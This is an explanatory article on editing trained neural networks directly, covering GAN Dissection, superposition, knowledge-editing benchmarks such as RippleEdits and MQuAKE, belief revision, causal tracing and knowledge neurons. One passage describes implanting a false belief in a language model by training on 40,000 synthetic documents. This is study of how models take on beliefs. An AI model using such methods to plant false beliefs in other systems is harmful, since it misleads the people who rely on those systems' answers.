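# Editing trained neural networks directly: methods, tools and limits

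## What it would mean to edit a neural network like an image

Model editing means changing how a trained neural network behaves by directly altering the numbers inside it, without training it again. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples, and in a large network nobody knows what most of the numbers do. People who want different behaviour usually reword their request or train the network further. In model editing, they try to find the part responsible and change it. Some of the early work, from about 2018, was on image generators, and much of the later work is on the language models behind chatbots.

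Image editing is a useful standard for network editing. Someone editing a photo can see the picture, select a lamp, darken it, look at the result and undo the change. A network editor would let someone do the same with a fact, concept or habit that a network has learned.

### The unlit lamp

*Turning off lights with model editing* (Sam Marks, 2023) retells a story that the computer scientist David Bau uses in talks. Bau's group wanted a picture of an ordinary bedroom with its lamps off, but could not get one by prompting an image generator. Marks tried three prompts on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and got one borderline success, with the whole room dark. Prompting may fail because captions probably seldom mention lamps that are off. Bau's group then turned to a separate generator, which was trained only on pictures of bedrooms and takes no text. They found a single unit in it that controlled the brightness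 of the lamps, and could dim them by setting its value by hand. Nobody edited DALL-E 2, so it remains unclear whether it has a similar lamp control.

The research behind this story had more mixed results. In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) found the unit by marking some of the lit pixels in one generated image and picking the unit that influenced them most. Raising its value brightened lamps convincingly. Lowering it often left an unrealistic dark patch over the lamp, and the group trained a second network, partly on image pairs in reversed order, to turn lights off properly.

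Marks also notes that light reflected off the wall stayed when the lamp went dim, and that two lamps in one picture changed together. Bau's group found about twenty other units for subtler effects like the reflected light. Cui and colleagues partly solved the problem of lamps changing together by changing the unit only inside a mask around the left lamp, which left the right lamp as it was. This works because the unit has a separate value at each location in the image, and the generator's internal layout matches the picture's.

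### Weights, activations and the path through a transformer

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a network learns in training and keeps fixed in use. Activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. The lamp unit's value was an activation, and Bau's group did not change the weights.

A layer small enough to check by hand shows the difference. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has one neuron, which computes a = ReLU(x − y), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The neuron's incoming weights are therefore 1 and −1. Its outgoing weights are 0 and 1, so the layer leaves x unchanged and adds a to y. This makes the second output the larger of x and y. For the input (8, 2), the activation a is 6 and the output is (8, 8). For (3, 5), x − y is negative, so a is 0 and the output is (3, 5).

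Changing the first outgoing weight from 0 to −1 turns the layer into a sorter. The input (8, 2) comes out as (2, 8), while (3, 5) still comes out as (3, 5). This is a weight edit, and it holds for every later input. An activation edit would instead leave the weights alone and force a to 0 during one run. Then (8, 2) would pass through unchanged, and on the next run the layer would work as before.

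The transformer, the design behind today's language models, repeats this pattern of reading, computing and adding many times. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately, with one weight matrix leading into its neurons and another leading out. Every layer adds its result to a running vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last block, another matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for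 each possible next token.

The small layer is an MLP layer with one neuron, and the pair (x, y) represents the residual stream. In real models the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and an MLP layer typically has four times that many neurons. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so an edit to an early layer can affect every layer after it.

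### Other ways to change an answer

Suppose someone wants a language model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Seattle", an example from the CS 221M lecture slides *Interventions*. The simplest method is prompting, in which the user first writes that the tower has moved. This changes only the input, and the effect lasts as long as the sentence remains in the conversation. Retrieval automates this by having a program look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt. The answer can then be corrected by editing a document, provided that the program finds it.

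An activation edit changes the numbers at some layer while the model processes text, and it lasts only while the code making the change keeps running. A weight edit changes values in the saved model, so it persists for every user and every conversation. Fine-tuning also changes the weights permanently. A person supplies examples of the wanted answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights, often all of them, to make those answers more likely. The person does not choose which mechanism changes.

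That last point is the main argument for editing a model rather than fine-tuning it. Nobody seems to have tried fine-tuning on the lamps, though Marks expects it would have worked. Marks gives the example of a model that writes economics papers. If the model trains on people's ratings of its papers, it may become both more truthful and more persuasive, since both qualities raise the ratings. Someone who could find separate mechanisms for the two could strengthen only truthfulness. Editing might also need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar inputs. All of these benefits depend on understanding the mechanism correctly, and Marks does not find the speculation about them especially compelling.

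### What an image editor offers

*Direct Manipulation* (Shneiderman, 1983) gives the standard description of what makes software such as an image editor pleasant to use. Shneiderman looked at text editors, spreadsheets and video games that people enjoyed, and found that they shared the same features: the object of interest is visible, actions are quick, small and reversible, and results appear at once. Undo mattered because it made people less anxious about destroying a file. These features apply to images, and then to networks, roughly as follows.

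| Function | In an image editor | Counterpart in a network editor |
|---|---|---|
| Readable view | The picture | A display of what weights or activations stand for, in terms that a person can check |
| Selection | An outline around the lamp | A way to pick out the weights or activations that carry one fact, concept or habit |
| Local change | New colours inside the outline only | A change to the chosen behaviour that leaves other behaviour alone |
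| Preview | The picture updates at once | Quick tests on many inputs, including unrelated ones |
| Layers | Separate sheets that a person can hide | Edits that sit apart from the base weights, with a switch for each |
| Undo | One keystroke | Return to the exact earlier weights, or removal of one edit among several |

A LoRA adapter is close to a layer in an image editor. It is a small set of extra weights that a program adds to a network's own, which stay frozen. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes an adapter for an image-editing model that turns off the lamps in a photo. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The paper also shows how much a "local" change can involve, since turning off a lamp alters brightness, colour temperature, shadows and reflections across the whole room.

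Image editors and network editors differ most in what a preview can show. A user can see a whole picture at once, but a network's behaviour depends on its input, so a preview can show only how it behaves on a sample of possible inputs.

### Painting with neurons

The closest thing to an image editor for a neural network came early and worked on networks that generate images. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images, a second learns to tell them from real photos, and the first improves by fooling the second.

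GAN Dissection first built a readable view of the generator by comparing where each unit in a layer was active with where a separate image-labelling program found a given object. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions covered. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, which is high given that the tables differed in colour, material and angle. Overlap alone does not prove that a unit draws the object, so GAN Dissection also forced sets of units to zero, then to a fixed high value, and measured how much more of the object appeared in the second case.

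Switching off sets of 20 units out of 512 removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only shrank. The group guesses that the generator had learned to treat chairs as part of what makes a conference room, so there was no separate choice to include them that could be switched off. The method could also repair a network. A person needed about ten minutes to find 20 units that produced visual glitches. With those units off, a standard measure of distance from real photos fell from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

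In the painting interface, GAN Paint, each button ("door", "brick" and so on) stands for 20 neurons, and a user scribbles on the image to switch them on or off at that spot (Bau and colleagues' project page, 2019). Doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that fitted the wall. In the sky or on a tree, the same 20 neurons usually produced nothing, because later layers suppressed the signal. A follow-up, *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020), adapted the generator to a user's own photo so that people could edit real pictures too.

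GAN Paint had a view, a selection tool and an instant preview, but its brush strokes edited activations, and each stroke changed only one picture. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, 2020) later used copy and paste to change the generator's weights so that, for instance, all its horses wore hats.

### Why a weight is unlike a pixel

A weight's meaning isn't visible the way a pixel's is, and changing a weight affects the answers to many inputs, whereas changing a pixel affects only one place in the image. In the small layer above, no weight is used only for the input (8, 2). Any change to the neuron's outgoing weights that alters the answer for (8, 2) also alters it for (9, 1) and for every other pair in which x is larger.

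A weight also can't be understood on its own. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares weights to the instructions in a compiled program. A weight determines how strongly one neuron drives another, but that means little to a reader who doesn't know what the two neurons represent. The first layer of a vision network is an exception, since its weights connect directly to red, green and blue and make sense as small images. The individual numbers in a transformer's residual stream mean even less. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match would produce a model that behaves identically.

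Erasing is also risky, because zero may carry information inside a network, whereas black is a safe choice for a deleted pixel. The CS 221M slides describe a three-matrix network that returns the larger of two numbers. For the inputs 3 and 5, one neuron has the value 2, which indicates that the second number is larger and blocks the first. Setting that neuron to zero lets both numbers through, so the network returns their sum, 8, instead of 5.

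A network can also pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is a property of the input or output that the model represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that features pack together this way when each is rare. The best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, with feature A pointing along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87).

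You can read how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction, adding the products, and counting a negative result as zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The result is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, which counts as zero, so all three readings are correct. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are each 0.5, half the true strength. The network can tolerate that error as long as features seldom occur together.

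Editing is harder because the features share neurons. Suppose someone tries to delete A by setting the first of the two neurons to zero. A then reads 0, as intended, but B and C, each active on its own, now read 0.75 instead of 1, because they also use that neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much of their toy geometry carries over to real networks, but real networks certainly face pressure to pack features together. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

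### The JPEG in the hex editor

Oliver Steele's essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* argues that this does not make weights unreadable. A JPEG photo looks like noise in a hex editor, a program that displays a file as raw numbers, but the picture is still there for a viewer that can decode the format. Steele argues that a viewer can also undo the blur of superposition, because superposition lays many sharp features over one another, like several exposures on one negative, rather than permanently discarding detail as a lossy copy does.

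The triangle supports this only in part, since features can be recovered perfectly one at a time but not two at once. Another difference is that people designed the JPEG format and published the rules for decoding it, while researchers have to infer a network's code from its behaviour. An image program also turns the altered picture back into a file, so a network editor would need a reliable way to turn changes in the readable view into changes in the weights. Steele calls what exists today "crude write access".

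Some pieces of a viewer for weights exist. Voss and colleagues replaced the numbers feeding into a car-detecting neuron in a vision network with pictures of what each input detects, and could see that the neuron detects windows above wheels. A literal picture of the weights is less helpful. *WeightScope* (Gerg, 2026) displays all of a network's weights and provides a brush that freezes or zeroes a region during training. Users can see which regions change and how much damage the brush does, but not what a region is for, so the tool is closer to the hex editor than to the photo viewer.

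Steele concedes that most of the reading so far happens in activations rather than weights, and a lasting edit has to change the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, shows that when two layers each hold features in superposition, the connections between those features overlap too. Many of the apparent connections are then by-products of superposition that do nothing useful, and some are as large as the real ones. The direct way to tell them apart is to remove each connection in turn and see whether the network gets worse, which would take a hundred trillion tests if each layer had ten million features.

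## Saying exactly what an edit should change

Someone who darkens a lamp in a photo can see which pixels ought to change. Someone who edits a language model has to write the equivalent down first, and the usual way of doing so is short. An edit request is a prompt and a new answer, where the model currently gives a different one. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, divide all possible inputs into two sets. The in-scope set holds every input that the new answer applies to, meaning the prompt and its rewordings. The out-of-scope set holds everything else. If f is the model before the edit, f′ the model after it and y the new answer, a perfect edit satisfies two conditions:

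- f′(x) = y for every in-scope input x
- f′(x) = f(x) for every out-of-scope input x

This definition doesn't account for the consequences of an edit. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the new answer is "Rome". The model should then answer "Italy" to the question "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" But the question isn't a rewording of the prompt, so the definition, read strictly, makes it out-of-scope and requires the model to keep answering "France". A usable definition therefore needs another set for the consequences of the edit, each with its own new answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define edits this way in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. For each edit, they list the related facts that should change, with the new answers, and the related facts that should stay the same.

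### Four scores for one edit

Researchers mostly use four measures, each a percentage of test questions. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer, and generality is the share of rewordings that get it. Locality is the share of out-of-scope questions that the model answers as it did before the edit. Portability is the share of questions about the edit's consequences that the model answers correctly. Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), in *Editing Across Languages*, also use "portability" for transfer to other tasks and other models. Some researchers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity" or the "neighborhood score".

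Here is an invented set of answers from a model before and after the Rome edit.

| Question | Before | Wanted | After | Measure | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Rome | Rome | Reliability | Yes |
| Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome | Rome | Generality | Yes |
| Where would a tourist find the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome | Paris | Generality | No |
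| Whose company built the Eiffel Tower? | Eiffel's | Eiffel's | Eiffel's | Locality | Yes |
| When did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1887 | 1887 | 1887 | Locality | Yes |
| Which city is the Colosseum in? | Rome | Rome | Rome | Locality | Yes |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris | Rome | Locality | No |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | Italy | Italy | Portability | Yes |
| Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | Seine | Tiber | Seine | Portability | No |
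| What language do most people near the Eiffel Tower speak? | French | Italian | French | Portability | No |

Reliability is 1 out of 1 (100%), generality 1 out of 2 (50%), locality 3 out of 4 (75%) and portability 1 out of 3 (33%). The answer for the tower's opening date is wrong, since it opened in 1889, but it still counts as a locality success because locality measures whether the edited model gives the same answer as the old one.

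### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

The table was easy to fill in because it includes only the clear cases. The edit seems to require that the tower's country become Italy and that the famous landmarks nearby become the Colosseum and the Pantheon. Other facts, such as who built the tower, should clearly stay the same. But the edit request doesn't specify how the tower came to be in Rome. If engineers moved it there, something else now stands on its old site in Paris. If it has always stood in Rome, it's unclear whether the 1889 World's Fair, for which Eiffel's company built it, took place there too.

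An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome doesn't by itself settle even which country the tower is in. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) show in *EVEDIT* that an edit has no definite consequences until someone states which old facts stay true, a set they call the deduction anchor. If the anchor is empty, nothing follows about the country, because "Rome is in Italy" is no longer available as a premise. If the anchor instead keeps every old fact that the edit doesn't contradict by itself, it includes both "Rome is in Italy" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France", and someone could just as well conclude that Rome is in France. Those two facts conflict once the edit is made, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

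Liu and colleagues expected a language model to become less sure when this happens, rather than start asserting everything. They tested this by telling models that a city lies near another city in a different country, then asking which country the first city is in. The models' confidence in their top answer fell, apparently by more in models that reason better. Because the test used prompts rather than weight edits, it shows that the request is ambiguous, but not that editing methods handle it badly.

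To fix this, they replace the bare fact with a description of an event that brings it about. A story in which Italy buys the Eiffel Tower and ships it to Rome implies that Rome is still in Italy and that Eiffel's company still built the tower. In their test set, each edit comes with such a story and five questions. The story leaves one of the questions open, and the correct answer to it is "I don't know".

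### The first tests of consequences

Two test sets from 2023 made portability a standard concern. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, which has 4,000 edits built from the public database Wikidata. Half are recent real facts and half are false ones, such as a new spouse for Bill Gates. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact, and they check six things:

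- **Logical generalization:** if the edit gives Prince a new brother, the brother also has Prince as a sibling.
- **Compositionality I:** the model can combine the edit with facts about the new answer, such as the new brother's profession.
- **Compositionality II:** the model can reach the edit from another subject, such as the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- **Subject aliasing:** the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".
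- **Preservation:** Prince's existing siblings are still his siblings.
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that change weights. ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods, which find the layer thought to hold a fact and change its weights by a formula, while MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes. Average scores ranged from 38 to 66% across models. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact did better, beating ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA. After ROME edits, the model GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical generalization questions correctly for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject, such as the Eiffel Tower.

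When an edited model got a consequence of the edit wrong, it usually gave a new wrong answer or a non-answer such as "unknown" instead of its old answer. This happened in at least 68% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined.

These averages can mislead because RippleEdits scores an edit's consequences only if the edit itself succeeded. A method that fails on hard edits is therefore scored only on the easier ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports scores based on between 18 and 99 of 100 attempted edits, and warns against comparing them directly.

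*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of two to four facts. One example changes the creator of the film character WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The answer used to be Emeryville, the home of Pixar, and should now be Beijing, since Watt worked for the university. The set has 9,218 items with invented edits like these and 1,868 with real changes, such as a new British prime minister.

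Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chain questions correctly. After MEMIT edits it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the chain questions, now marked against the new answers. ROME reached 7.4%, or 19.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues also tried leaving the weights alone and storing the edits in a searchable list. Their program, MeLLo, has the model split each question into steps and check each step against the list. It reached 38.9% with GPT-J, so the model could often follow the chain when it had the new facts in front of it. (Some of MQuAKE's edits contradicted one another when applied together, and Zhong and colleagues corrected their main test sample in 2024.)

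### Newer results

Direct weight editing still does poorly on these tests. Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, updated more of the facts that should have changed than ROME or MEMIT did, but it also damaged more neighbouring facts. Damage was more common when the facts to be preserved produced activations similar to the edited fact's at the edited layer, though this is only a correlation. GPT-J dates from 2021, but results on a newer model are also poor. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT on Llama 3.1 8B and got 10.3% on MQuAKE's two-step questions and 3.5% on its four-step ones. In *Benchmarking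 Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli et al. (2026) built a test set from logical rules and similarly found that models recalled the edited facts but were weaker on related ones.

Li and colleagues also noticed that an edited model may say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then correct itself to Paris a sentence later. They argue that this is a flaw in the whole idea of overwriting isolated facts. As evidence, they forced an unedited model to begin with the new answer and found that it went on to contradict that answer up to 95.6% of the time. This isn't surprising, since the model's weights all still favour Paris, and it is weak evidence of what a thorough edit would do. More usefully, they found that adding a story of how the change happened cut the rate to 6.6%, and brought it close to zero in the edited models.

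They then trained each model to reproduce, without seeing the story, the reasoning it gave when it had the story. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's two-step accuracy to 67.0%, but to only 14.8% when the training left out the story. On Qwen 2.5 7B, leaving out the story lowered accuracy much less, from 75.3% to 62.0%, but the model contradicted itself in 54.4% of cases.

Two other projects also did well by training on more than a bare fact or a single prompt. After 100 edits, the method in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) got 75% of unseen consequences right on a corrected version of MQuAKE. Training on the edited facts alone damaged the unedited ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested much more distant consequences. After implanting the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked the model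 to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit mostly failed to carry facts into such tasks. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks written as if the fact were true, often succeeded, except with blatantly false facts.

So the methods that best extend an edit to its consequences are forms of training, and they lose much of the precision that made direct editing attractive.

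### Is an edit a revision of belief?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing has problems more basic than its methods. If an edited model should accept a new fact and keep its other answers consistent, then editing is a case of belief revision, the question of how a rational agent should change its mind. Philosophers have worked on this for decades without agreeing on an answer. Under the classical theory, from 1985, an agent should restore consistency by giving up the beliefs that explain least, but there is no accepted rule for identifying them. Bayesian theories replace all-or-nothing belief with probabilities, and the correct revision then depends on the agent's earlier beliefs.

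Even for a simple edit, it can be hard to say what else should change. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it's not obvious whether it should call both American, both Canadian, or something else. If it learns that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that the species is venomous should change, but few people could say by how much. A request such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source, so it's unclear whether a model should accept it at all. And it may be wrong to say that a language model has beliefs, if it imitates many different writers rather than holding one view of its own.

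Hase and colleagues tested editing on artificial data so that they would know the right answers. They generated sentences about 100,000 facts in which, for example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on them. A Bayesian model of the same data supplied the correct probabilities after each edit. They edited the transformer by training a very small LoRA adapter. The edited transformer gave the new answer to the edited prompt every time, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, it answered that question correctly 1% of the time.

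One reply is that an editor doesn't need a theory of rational belief. To make a useful edit, people only need to agree, for a stated set of inputs, on which answers should change, which should stay the same, and where the model may say that it doesn't know. Software engineers similarly write tests for a program without describing everything it might do.

I think this reply deals with much of the problem of definition. Many practical edits concern real changes, so the answers can be looked up. When Britain gets a new prime minister, for example, anyone can find out who that person is married to. For invented facts, the person making the edit can choose the answers. Liu and colleagues do this with event stories, and Slocum and colleagues do it with a description several paragraphs long of the world in which the fact holds. The artificial world in Hase and colleagues' experiment is another example,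 since its designers decided which facts depend on which and how much weight new evidence gets.

The reply answers the other half of the objection less well. Users will ask questions that aren't on the list, and the model will answer them somehow. Hase and colleagues point out that a few training steps that make "Rome" more likely after one prompt have no obvious connection to revising everything that depends on that answer, since models aren't trained to make such revisions. The 1% result is consistent with this worry, but it comes from one editing method on a tiny model, and Slocum and colleagues' results show that a larger model with richer training data can do far better. A stated set of inputs defines success only on that set. Whether that success carries over to other inputs has to be tested, and there is evidence that standard scores mislead. Hase and colleagues still consider model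 editing necessary, and want more tests with a known right answer.

### One belief or the concepts around it

Test questions should also check whether an edit has damaged the model's broader concepts. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a 2026 essay from ICLR Blogposts, distinguishes changing a single belief from changing the concepts that organise many beliefs, and advises, "Edit the belief, not the overall worldview." An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location should affect a small group of similar prompts, but an edit that changes how the model relates any landmark to its city, or any capital to its country, affects many facts at once. The essay offers no experiments, and the line between a belief and a concept is partly a matter of judgement.

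Still, the distinction helps in choosing test questions. If the edited model puts the Louvre in Rome, the edit may have moved Paris's landmarks in general rather than just the Eiffel Tower. If it puts Rome in France, it has kept the tower in France by changing which country Rome is in. Either model could score 100% on reliability and generality, so the out-of-scope questions need to include other landmarks in Paris and other facts about Rome, as well as unrelated topics.

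## Finding where to make the edit

An edit request specifies what should change but not which weights to change. GPT-J, a common test model, has 28 layers and six billion weights to choose from. In 2021 and 2022, researchers introduced two methods for finding the weights that hold a given fact. A 2023 experiment showed that the better-known method, causal tracing, gives almost no indication of where an edit to that fact will work.

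### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally. The program saves all the activations and notes the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** The program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
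3. **Restored run.** The program adds the same noise again, but at one token position and one layer it puts back the vector saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The third step is repeated for every position and layer, which gives a map of how much of the answer each vector brings back.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after restoring one vector (invented numbers). The noise lowered the probability by 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is the total effect. Restoring the vector raised it by 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, which is that vector's indirect effect and about 55% of the loss.

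A high score shows that the vector carries enough information for later layers to produce the answer. It doesn't show which weights put the information there, because a vector in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model is about to answer there.

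"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compares the effects of restoring MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability, and attention outputs recovered only 1.6. In another test, restoring a vector from an early layer had no effect when the MLP layers were held at their corrupted outputs, so the vector must work through the MLP layers that come after it.

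From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. To check, they applied their editing method, ROME, at every combination of layer and token position. It worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, so the best place to edit was, on average, the place tracing had identified.

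### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for single neurons inside the MLP layers. They gave BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

Each neuron gets a score for each prompt. Let w̄ be the neuron's normal value, and P(w) the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron is set to w. The score is

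score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

The program raises the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up how much the probability changes at each step. If nothing else changes, the total is P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.31 without the neuron, the score is 0.09.

Dai and colleagues kept the high-scoring neurons that turned up in most wordings of the same fact. This left about four per fact, but they had adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five, so the number doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. When they instead picked the most active neurons, setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

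They also changed these neurons' outgoing weights to replace one answer with another. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to an equal number of random neurons never succeeded.

Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found their main site in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Causal tracing tests whether restoring one vector is enough to recover the answer, and the main site it found was at the subject. Dai and colleagues tested how much worse the answer gets without a given neuron, and only at the blank, where the model produces the answer. A neuron there could matter because it helps to output the word "Dublin", even if the model retrieved the fact earlier.

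The neuron method also worked poorly for editing a different kind of model, GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues tested it, the model gave the false new answer a higher probability than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit and 100% with ROME.

### Does the trace predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. But if tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also work for individual facts: a fact that traces to layer 18 should be easier to edit at layer 18 than at layer 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

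"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J already knew through the model's MLP layers. Many of the traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some peaked at layers 1 to 3, for instance, and others at layers 16 to 20. The paper then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. Its main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

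At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the trace, or from both:

| Measure of success | Layer alone | Trace alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
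| New answer to the edited prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| New answer to rewordings | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Similar subjects left unchanged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The first row is weaker evidence than the second. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict, and much of it probably came from failures at that last layer. In the second row, success on rewordings varied more, and the trace still added only 2.4 points.

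Hase and colleagues then looked for cases where the link might hold. Most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them, so they tested the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and got the same result. They also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The trace helped most when the edit closely imitated tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, but even then it added only 3.2 points.

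Tracing may not show where to edit a fact, because an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries information about the fact, while the success of an edit depends on where a change can alter the model's answer.

This result shows that tracing a fact is not a good way to choose which layer to edit, at least for short factual statements in models of up to six billion weights. It also undermines the common argument that a successful edit proves the fact was stored where the edit was made. It doesn't show that the traces are wrong about where information appears, or that facts are spread evenly through the model. It is also consistent with Meng and colleagues' advice to edit at the last subject token, and with their guess that many of the middle layers would work.

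### Newer evidence

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using the word "located" for three different findings, none of which guarantees the others. Researchers may be able to read a fact from the activations at some place in the network, change the model's answer by interfering with those activations, or change it by editing the weights there.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give a reason for the mismatch. They looked for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through a few chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt with "Bill Gates" as the name. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need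 the skipped layers.

Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one backup, a longer and deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a step the model needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. They reached this idea by changing activations, so it still needs to be tested with weight edits.

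The best layer also seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best single layer for a whole test set with the best layer for each fact. On one set of false facts, the single layer scored 99.95% on Llama 2 7B, against 100% for layers chosen fact by fact. The largest gap they report across the three models was about eight points, on biographies in Gemma 3 12B. The fact-by-fact scores are inflated because the researchers chose each layer after seeing the result. A good layer found on a tenth of the data usually worked on the rest.

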